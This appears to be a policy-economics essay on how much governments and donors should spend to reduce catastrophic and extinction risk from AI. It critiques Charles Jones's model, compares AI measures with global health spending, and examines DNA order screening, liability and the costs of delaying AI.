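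A 0.1 percent chance of extinction could justify no spending, because the curve relating spending to its effect is exponential. The first dollar achieves more than any later one, but only slightly more than the second, and there is a limit to what it can achieve. If its benefit is worth less than a dollar, so is the benefit of every dollar after it.

Real safety budgets rarely work like this. A government would presumably start with the cheapest measures, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, and these might do far more per dollar than the hundredth billion it spent. If the curve fell steeply at first, some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1 percent. A curve on which the first dollar's effect had no limit would be just as unrealistic, because it would justify spending something on every imaginable danger.

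### A check in dollars

The baseline result fails a simple check because the spending would cost about four times what its benefits are worth, which cannot be true of the best budget. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8 percent of it comes to about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, a figure that Jones himself gives.

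The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but he seems to weigh the benefit against the loss of only one year's consumption. Counting ten years of lost consumption removes the *T* from the condition for zero spending. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget is zero. With Jones's more exact equation, the risk must exceed about 2.4 percent per decade before any spending is worthwhile, instead of about 0.24 percent. The AI specialists' median estimate of extinction risk, 3 percent by 2100 or about 0.4 percent per decade, lies between those two thresholds. In the simulations, the share of runs with a budget of zero would rise well above a third.

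Jones has not withdrawn the figures. He later published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract repeats the main claims. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he again gave an average slightly above 8 percent of GDP, and zero in about a third of the simulations. In a response to the paper, Chevalier wrote that its core conclusion seemed "incontrovertible" and did not raise this problem.

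The rough calculation holds up better, though its result has to be spread over the whole ten-year period. An elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth $10 million give a total of $1,000 per person, or $100 a year. For the United States, that comes to about $34 billion a year. This is about a ninth of the 1 percent of GDP that Jones recommends as a minimum, but nearly six times what the government spends on the older programmes most like AI safety work.

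One can also calculate, without the curve, how much each budget would have to reduce the risk to justify the spending. The figures below count only American lives, valued at $10 million each, and assume ten years of spending. Discounting would raise the required reductions somewhat.

| American spending per year | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0003 pp |
| $10 billion | 0.003 pp |
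| $100 billion | 0.03 pp |
| $310 billion, or 1% of GDP | 0.09 pp |
| $4.9 trillion, or 15.8% of GDP | 1.4 pp |

In a talk in August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. If the risk is 1 percent, that budget would have to remove 3 percent of the risk to be worthwhile, which isn't absurd. A budget of 1 percent of GDP would have to remove 9 percent of the risk, and the baseline of 15.8 percent of GDP would have to remove more than all of it.

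*The Economics of p(doom)*, a separate model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds that people should spend very large sums and, in some cases, should prefer not to develop transformative AI. It needs the same check before anyone treats it as confirmation.

### Nobody has measured what the money buys

Both calculations assume that spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley choose a reduction of 0.1 percentage points because it seems a low bar. Jones lets the effectiveness of spending vary from almost nothing to almost complete, and argues that his result holds over most of that range, but the width of the range isn't evidence that spending works. He also draws evenly from the range, which treats spending a year's GDP as equally likely to eliminate 90 percent of the removable risk as 10 percent, and no experiment supports that. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded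 by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and added that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse.

It's also unclear what the money would pay for. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. After hearing Jones present the paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in *i think we will be ok* that the only known method was to slow AI's progress dramatically, and that this wouldn't happen because AI is too valuable. Slowing down isn't the only method, since companies can protect their models from theft without it, but Gans is right that some of the strongest measures have costs that don't appear in a safety budget.

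If the remedy is to slow AI down, the main drawback is that people give up some of its benefits. In earlier work, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are not very averse to risk would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in return. More cautious people would accept 2 percent or less, because they value a long life more than extra possessions. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even the cautious would accept about 25 percent, since a selfish person cares little whether cancer or AI kills them. Few people would want a government to act on these numbers, but they show that a case for slowing AI needs its own calculation, one that counts lost cures as well as lives saved.

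### Stretching the value of a life

Studies of the VSL typically involve changes in risk of about 0.01 pp (1 in 10,000). Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to pay to avoid a 1 in 100 chance, so multiplying by the VSL can overstate what people are able to pay to avoid large risks. Jones's model partly allows for this, since each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. The problem is smaller for Shulman and Thornley, whose package changes each American's risk by 0.055 pp, about five times the change in a typical VSL study.

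Lashkari and Chevalier both point out that people may also value the survival of humanity differently from the sum of their own lives. Chevalier looked at what the United States spends to prevent extinction by asteroid. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending halved the danger, which lowers the chance of death over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points for each of 340 million Americans. That prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value that Jones uses.

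This is a useful warning about what governments will do, but weak evidence about what they should do. The halving is her own guess, and the public seems to want more asteroid defence than the budget suggests. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of adults thought NASA should not work on it. Her other explanation is that countries free-ride. When one country deflects an asteroid, it protects all the others, so they have less reason to pay. The same is true of research that makes AI safer. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason for countries to share the cost. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but could be a bargain for a group of countries.

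Jones opens with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and cost the United States about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity. If people gave up that much to limit a 0.3 percent risk, he suggests, they should be willing to give up as much to limit a similar risk from AI. But the 4 percent loss resulted from lockdowns, fear and millions of private decisions, not from a chosen budget, and Jones himself says there is little sense that it was the right amount. The loss also occurred over a short period, whereas 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades adds up to a whole year's output. In one respect the comparison understates the case for spending on AI risk, because Covid-19 mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill children, who would lose many more years of life.

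### Several catastrophes at once

A government that assessed seven dangers separately and gave each of them 15.8 percent of GDP would have to spend 111 percent of GDP in total. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that assessing dangers separately causes problems even when total spending is far below GDP.

In their example, two catastrophes will strike in the future, and each would halve people's consumption. People facing both would give up 40 percent of their present and future consumption to avert one, and 60 percent to avert both. Suppose that averting each one costs 35 percent. Each is worth averting on its own, because 40 is more than 35. But once people have committed to averting one, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35 percent it costs, so they should avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

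Paying to avert one catastrophe makes people poorer, and sacrifices hurt more the poorer they are, so paying to avert a second feels harder. Choosing the most serious danger and then working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes where people do best by averting only the second and third, even though averting the first looks by far the most worthwhile.

Facing another danger can also make averting a catastrophe worth more. People in the example would give up 33 percent to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, compared with 40 percent when they face two. The other catastrophe could make them poor, and poor people suffer more from a further loss. For catastrophes that kill, the effect can be the opposite, since preventing death by AI is worth less to someone who will probably die in a nuclear war. Jones allows for this in his discount factor but thinks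 the other risks are too small to matter much.

These complications apply only to sacrifices that are large compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or little more than 0.1 percent of American GDP. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for a sum that size, but not for a budget of 8 or 16 percent of GDP, even with the arithmetic corrected.

### People who are not yet born

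Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), but they leave future generations out of the main calculation. One reason is that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Another is that the premise would justify extreme sacrifices. If extinction would prevent trillions of good lives, almost any sacrifice today is worth making to reduce its probability slightly. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, whose residents would live in isolation in case they had to restart civilisation. Voters would remove that government from office, and Shulman and Thornley think the voters would be right to object.

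They also argue that little would be lost by leaving future people out of the analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and measures against the same danger make each other less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 points. Extra spending for the sake of future people would therefore reduce the risk by less and less.

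Ord, whose probabilities they use, disagreed that concern for the future has to lead to extreme demands. He replied that most people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, yet do not conclude that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. Someone can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what the present generation must give up. He also thought that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without counting future lives, for instance because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations. In *The Precipice*, he made the moderate proposal that the world spend at least 100 times more on existential risks, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1 percent of world income in the long run.

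Shulman and Thornley answered that they were criticising one argument for longtermism, and that Ord's alternatives don't tell a government when to stop spending. An official who believes that extinction would break a precious chain still doesn't know how much $1 billion must reduce the risk to be worth spending. Cost-benefit analysis gives her a number, though it depends on a guess about how effective the spending would be.

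They do include concern for future generations, by counting what living people would pay to protect them. American regulators did something similar for wheelchair access when they counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors of a catastrophe, even though the refuges would do little for most people alive now.

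One version of Jones's model adds a future population the same size as today's and counts each of those lives as twice as valuable as the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the optimal budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones presents this version as an extra because he thinks selfishness alone justifies large budgets. Future people matter much more to the result when all ten years of cost are counted. Including them then raises the baseline budget from zero to a little under 3 percent of GDP a year.

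## Weighing AI risk against other uses of the money

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money, because the test doesn't compare the programme with other uses of the money. Paying for a small reduction in AI risk may be a good choice for a government that would otherwise have widened a motorway, but a bad one for a donor who would otherwise have bought mosquito nets.

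### What $1 billion has to achieve

If global health programmes can save a life for $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. An AI measure that costs $1 billion saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. If the event would kill ten million people, the measure has to lower its chance by 2 percentage points.

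Governments of rich countries usually accept a much higher price for each expected death prevented. At $10 million, roughly the American value of a statistical life, spending $1 billion is justified if it prevents 100 expected deaths. Reducing the probability of the event that kills ten million people by 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

| Deaths in the event | Cut that matches global health, at $5,000 a life | Cut that justifies the cost at $10 million a life |
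|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0025 pp | 0.00000125 pp |
| 830 million, a tenth of humanity | 0.024 pp | 0.000012 pp |
| 10 million | 2 pp | 0.001 pp |
| 1 million | 20 pp | 0.01 pp |
| 100,000, about the toll at Hiroshima | Impossible | 0.1 pp |

The last row is impossible for the donor because even a measure that prevented an otherwise certain attack would save only 100,000 people, half as many as the health programmes would save.

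The right-hand column values every life at the American figure, wherever the person lives. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the US government counted only its own citizens and the event struck all countries equally, the cuts would have to be about 25 times larger. For ten million deaths, the required cut would be 0.025 pp, still far below 2 pp.

How much to spend on preventing WMD-scale harm short of extinction therefore depends mostly on who is paying. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, and could give to global health instead, would fund a measure to prevent an attack as deadly as one atomic bomb only if it were remarkably effective. That donor's reason to fund work on AI risk is mainly to prevent events that would kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A government can justify spending large sums to prevent much smaller disasters, because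 its usual alternatives also cost millions of dollars per life saved.

If the government valued foreigners' lives too, as one could argue it should, malaria nets would be a better use of money than the AI measure, but they would also be a better use than most of its spending on road safety and hospitals at home. That is a strong argument for more foreign aid, but not for cutting AI safety in particular.

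A single measure may also protect against disasters of several sizes, and the benefits add up. If $1 billion cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, of an event killing ten million people by 0.5 points, and of an event killing one million by 3 points, it would prevent 80,000, 50,000 and 30,000 expected deaths respectively. The total of 160,000 is close to the number of deaths the same money could prevent through global health programs, although none of the three figures is close on its own.

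### Whether $5,000 is still the right price

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved for grants from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. A net costs about $6 to provide, so saving one life takes roughly 900 nets.

More recent totals are similar. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life. It counted only lives saved by grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, so those grants probably cost less per life than this average. But these are forecasts, and GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". Costs also vary widely by place. GiveWell estimates that saving a life with vitamin A costs between $1,000 and $8,500.

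The next $1 billion will probably save fewer lives than the last. GiveWell used to require programmes to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to very poor people. In 2026 it lowered the minimum to six times, so the weakest programme it will fund now costs about a third more for the same benefit.

Coefficient Giving is providing $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and it expects the growth in funding to let tens of thousands more children reach the age of five, along with other benefits. It believes that its earlier commitments, slightly more than $1 billion over a decade, saved over 100,000 lives, which suggests a cost nearer $10,000 per life. At that cost, the AI measure's targets fall by half, to 0.00125 percentage points for extinction and 1 percentage point for the event that kills ten million people.

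Counting years of life rather than lives, by contrast, would raise the AI measure's targets, perhaps by half, because GiveWell's main programmes mostly save children under five, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. All these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about what the AI measure would achieve.

### Measures that would be useful anyway

A measure against AI catastrophe competes less with other causes if it also helps them. One example is screening DNA orders. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. If an AI system helped someone design a virus, that person would still need the physical DNA, so the check could stop the attack. It could also stop an attack by a trained biologist who had never used AI.

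Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an analysis of mandatory screening in Britain that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect a broadly similar ratio in the United States. The British ratio depends on assumptions about how many attacks screening would prevent. The report argues for a legal requirement, and two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI policy.

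A donor comparing charities would find a return of 3.5 to 1 unimpressive, since saving a life for $5,000 returns 2,000 to 1 if the life is worth $10 million. But suppliers, not donors, pay for most of the screening, and they presumably recover some of the cost from laboratories. Software is cheap and sometimes free, while the skilled staff who review suspicious orders can cost more. The public share is small. Congress.wiki describes a bill that would authorise $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop screening standards.

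Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but Hovde and colleagues report expert estimates that a fifth of orders go unscreened. Screening that last fifth may be worth more than screening all the rest, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. The suppliers that don't screen have a reason not to start because, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out, they avoid a cost that their competitors bear.

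In November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that serves only them can still skip the screening.

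Support for closing this gap is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both American parties and parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Yet fewer than 50 people in the world work on the problem full-time, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

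Screening could also become less effective as AI improves. The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it stays dangerous but no longer resembles a known threat. AI can also help someone split a design into parts that each look harmless. A law that required only today's checks might therefore lose much of its value within a few years.

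DNA screening does nothing for a person whom biased software has turned down for a job. Other measures can reduce both catastrophic risk and present harms:

| Measure | What else it could help with | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological attacks without AI, and misuse of toxins | DNA suppliers and their customers, with some public money for standards |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Fraud, privacy breaches and chatbots that harm users | Developers, and the agency that reads the reports |
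| Independent audits | Bias and privacy | Usually developers |
| Computer security | Ordinary hacking and theft of customers' data | Whoever runs the systems |
| Liability for damage | Compensation for people whom AI has already harmed | Developers and their insurers, after the harm |
| Research on controlling superhuman AI | Little so far, apart from more reliable products | Companies, donors and governments |
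| Limits on chips or on training | Little, and they may hold back useful AI | Chip makers, developers and the people who would have used the AI |

The overlap depends on how officials design the measure. An audit that tests only for help with nerve agents will not find bias, and a reporting rule that covers only deaths will miss most fraud.

### Measures with one purpose, and measures that conflict

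In late 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for research on controlling superhuman AI. Such research may make current products more reliable, but its main purpose is to prevent a danger that may never arrive. If it fails, or if nobody builds superhuman AI, the money will have achieved little. The research therefore has to reduce that one risk enough to justify its whole cost. Malaria nets also serve mainly one purpose, but trials have shown that they work.

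Some measures reduce one harm by making another problem worse. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to make it harder for China to develop military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge. The US Treasury paid almost none of this. Nvidia's shareholders bore the loss, and China's hospitals, drug researchers and armed forces all had less access to the chips. The US government agreed to allow the sales again that summer.

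Limits on the open release of AI models create a similar conflict with work on bias. More money does not remove such conflicts, so officials have to decide which harm matters more or narrow the rule until it does less damage.

### Why it matters who pays

A public grant comes from a budget that could have paid for vaccines or teachers. A rule that makes a developer pay for an audit takes nothing from that budget except the salaries of the officials who enforce it. The developer might otherwise have spent the money on a larger data centre or lower prices, but almost certainly not on malaria nets, and the official who wrote the rule couldn't have sent it to a malaria programme either. The audit should therefore prevent more harm than it costs, but it needn't save a life for every $5,000.

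A levy falls between the two. Suppose a government takes 1 percent of $100 billion in AI revenue. Before it collects the money, the alternative is whatever the companies and their customers would have done with it. Afterwards, the treasury has $1 billion that could buy nets. If legislators would have passed the levy only to fund AI safety, nets were never a real alternative. If they would have passed it anyway, the money is like any other tax revenue and has to meet the same standard.

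Taxpayers may bear part of the cost of regulation even though it does not appear in the government's budget. If a DNA supplier raises its prices to pay for screening, a university may cover the increase from a federal research grant. Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Hopkins lists this among the risks of a screening law. Hovde and colleagues think it unlikely, because free screening tools exist and small suppliers mostly make specialised products. They also found in interviews that the main cost came from uncertainty about how much screening was enough, so a clear rule might save suppliers money.

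Liability makes developers pay in proportion to the damage they cause, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. At $10 million a life, ten million deaths would be a loss of $100 trillion, which no company could pay, and if everyone died, no one would be left to bring a claim. Even if the courts work perfectly, a company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do many times that much damage. Compulsory insurance or rules set in advance could provide some of the missing incentive.

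### What delay would cost

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a simple model of when to stop using AI. Each year of running advanced AI makes people 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should keep the AI running. At a risk of 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and they should stop at once.

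Jones says that both probabilities are "completely made up", and the result depends heavily on them. It also depends on how quickly people's preferences change as they grow richer, when another 10 percent matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If this change is slow, they run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer. If it is faster, they stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and taken a 4 percent chance of extinction. In a more detailed version of the model, cautious people refuse an extinction risk above 2.6 percent even in return for infinite wealth, because wealth can bring them only limited satisfaction.

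We can compare AI's medical benefits with its risk directly by counting lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve the death rate, as in one of Jones's scenarios, a year's delay would mean about 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1 percent of deaths, the delay would mean 600,000 deaths, and a cut of 0.0075 percentage points would offset them.

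Delay is much harder to justify as protection against harm short of extinction. Even if it caused only those 600,000 deaths, it would have to cut the chance of an event that kills ten million people by 6 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Screening DNA or securing hospital computers would reduce some of the same danger without holding back medical research. These figures probably overstate the deaths from delay, though, because new drugs take years to test, so a year's delay in AI would not necessarily delay every treatment by a year. Researchers could also keep using existing models for drug research during a pause on the most capable ones.

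A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. The post assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth a year with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that research during the pause lowers the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause's effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause helps only if people continue to value extra wealth and either they care a great deal about the future or the research achieves the larger cut in risk. The post warns against taking the numbers too literally, and a later note reports an error in a further calculation of the best pause length.

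Jones also writes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further. The case for delay depends on how people would use the time. Waiting could save far more lives than it lost if researchers found better ways to control AI, but if it only let less careful developers catch up, everyone would have given up the benefits without reducing the risk.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

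A calculation based on expected deaths would give almost no weight to the harm from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and used software to help choose whom to investigate. Families fell into debt, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

There is a good case for putting such victims first, even if preventing a catastrophe would save more lives. A government that has wrongly taken a family's money owes it repayment, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. The people harmed are often poor or members of minorities, and they have usually had no say in the use of the software. It is also much easier to check whether a family got its money back than whether a research grant prevented an extinction.

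This case is strongest where someone has a duty to repair the harm, and weaker for a foundation that had no part in causing it. Such a foundation might still prefer to relieve suffering it can see, but then it should also compare biased software with malaria, which harms people just as certainly and kills about 600,000 a year.

Societies usually learn to reduce a danger after it has caused harm. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, and regulators tightened drug laws after drugs had injured people. The argument for acting before a catastrophe is that this method fails if the first disaster kills everyone or leaves people unable to correct their mistake. Protection against such a disaster has to come before proof that it is necessary, so some of the money will probably be wasted.

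Richards and his co-authors argue in Noema that there would be warnings before extinction. AI depends on people to mine metals, build chips and run power stations, and would do so until machines had taken over the whole supply chain. People could reconsider at each step. This is a fair reason to doubt that extinction will come suddenly, but it is less reassuring about an engineered virus, which a person could use AI to make long before machines ran the economy. Warnings also help only if governments can respond in time. DNA screening is cheap and has support from both parties, yet the United States replaced its 2024 framework in 2026, and the new policy will not take full effect until October 2027.

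A child's death from malaria is irreversible too, but extinction would also leave nobody to learn from it or rebuild. The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for WMD-scale harm, because after an attack that killed ten million people, most of humanity would survive and could improve its defences. The case for spending to prevent such an attack therefore has to rest more on the number of lives at stake and the low cost of the preventive measure.

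A problem is urgent if waiting makes it harder to solve, however large or certain it is. A large danger may not be urgent if nobody yet knows what to do about it. Coefficient Giving is spending more on health now partly because it expects other donors to arrive later, when the cheapest ways to save lives may already have funding. A rule on AI may be urgent because companies will find it harder to change a system once millions of people depend on it.

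Consent also matters, because most people have never agreed to let a few companies risk their lives, however small the risk, and patients waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a delay either. Jones's model implies that poor people would accept more risk than rich people in return for growth, because extra income matters more to them. A decision made only in rich countries, whether to speed up or to slow down, could therefore impose the wrong choice on billions of people. A vote or an international agreement would give the people who bear the risk a say in what to do about it, though it would not make the estimates more accurate.

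### A procedure for an official

An official who has to choose between two measures could take six steps:

1. State the harm, including how many people it would kill and over what period it might happen.
2. Find out what the money would do otherwise, and whether anyone could actually move it there.
3. Estimate how much the next dollar would lower the risk, and compare this with the reduction needed to match the alternative.
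4. Add the benefits for other problems and subtract any damage to them, including the cost of delay.
5. Ask who would suffer the harm, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether anyone could correct a mistake.
6. Choose, and write down what evidence would change the decision.

An official in the American health department with $100 million a year for ten years could fund a team to test whether advanced AI models can help with biological weapons and work with developers to block that help. The official could instead fund prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, a measure Shulman and Thornley take from the Biden administration's plans.

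The harm is a pandemic that kills ten million people within the decade. The money has to stay in the department, so it can't go to malaria nets abroad. The official estimates a 10 percent chance of a natural pandemic of this size, since one as bad as Covid-19 comes about once a century. She guesses that the vaccines would prevent a twentieth of the deaths in any pandemic, while the tests would prevent a quarter of AI-assisted attacks but no natural outbreaks.

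| Chance of an AI-assisted attack in ten years | Expected deaths the tests prevent | Expected deaths the vaccines prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12,500 | 52,500 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| 2.5% | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 5% | 125,000 | 75,000 |

Both measures easily pass the government's cost-benefit test. Even the lowest figure, 12,500 deaths, includes about 500 Americans, whose lives the government values at $5 billion, five times the $1 billion cost. Spending the same money on bed nets, at $5,000 a life, would save more people than either measure. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is above or below 2.5 percent, which nobody knows.

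The answer also depends on the size of the attack. Shulman and Thornley combine two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to get a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 1 percent per decade. If half of that danger came from AI-assisted attacks, the tests would prevent about a million expected deaths and the vaccines fewer than half a million. These estimates rely on crowd forecasts, which are weak evidence for an event that has never happened.

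The vaccines would be useful even if AI never helped a terrorist. The tests would inform officials about the danger, which would improve later decisions. They would also need far less than $100 million a year at first, because few people understand both virology and language models. Fairness doesn't clearly favour either measure, since both protect people who never agreed to the risk. People could still improve the defences after a pandemic that killed ten million, so irreversibility favours the tests only if the official is mainly worried about a much larger attack.

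The official could sensibly spend $20 million a year on the tests and $80 million on the vaccines. Some of the testing money should pay to repeat the randomized trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks, using current models and enough participants to detect a doubling of success. The official could decide in advance to move another $20 million to the tests if participants with AI succeeded at least twice as often as those without it. If the trial reliably ruled out an effect that large, and trained biologists did no better with AI either, she could move half the testing money to vaccines.
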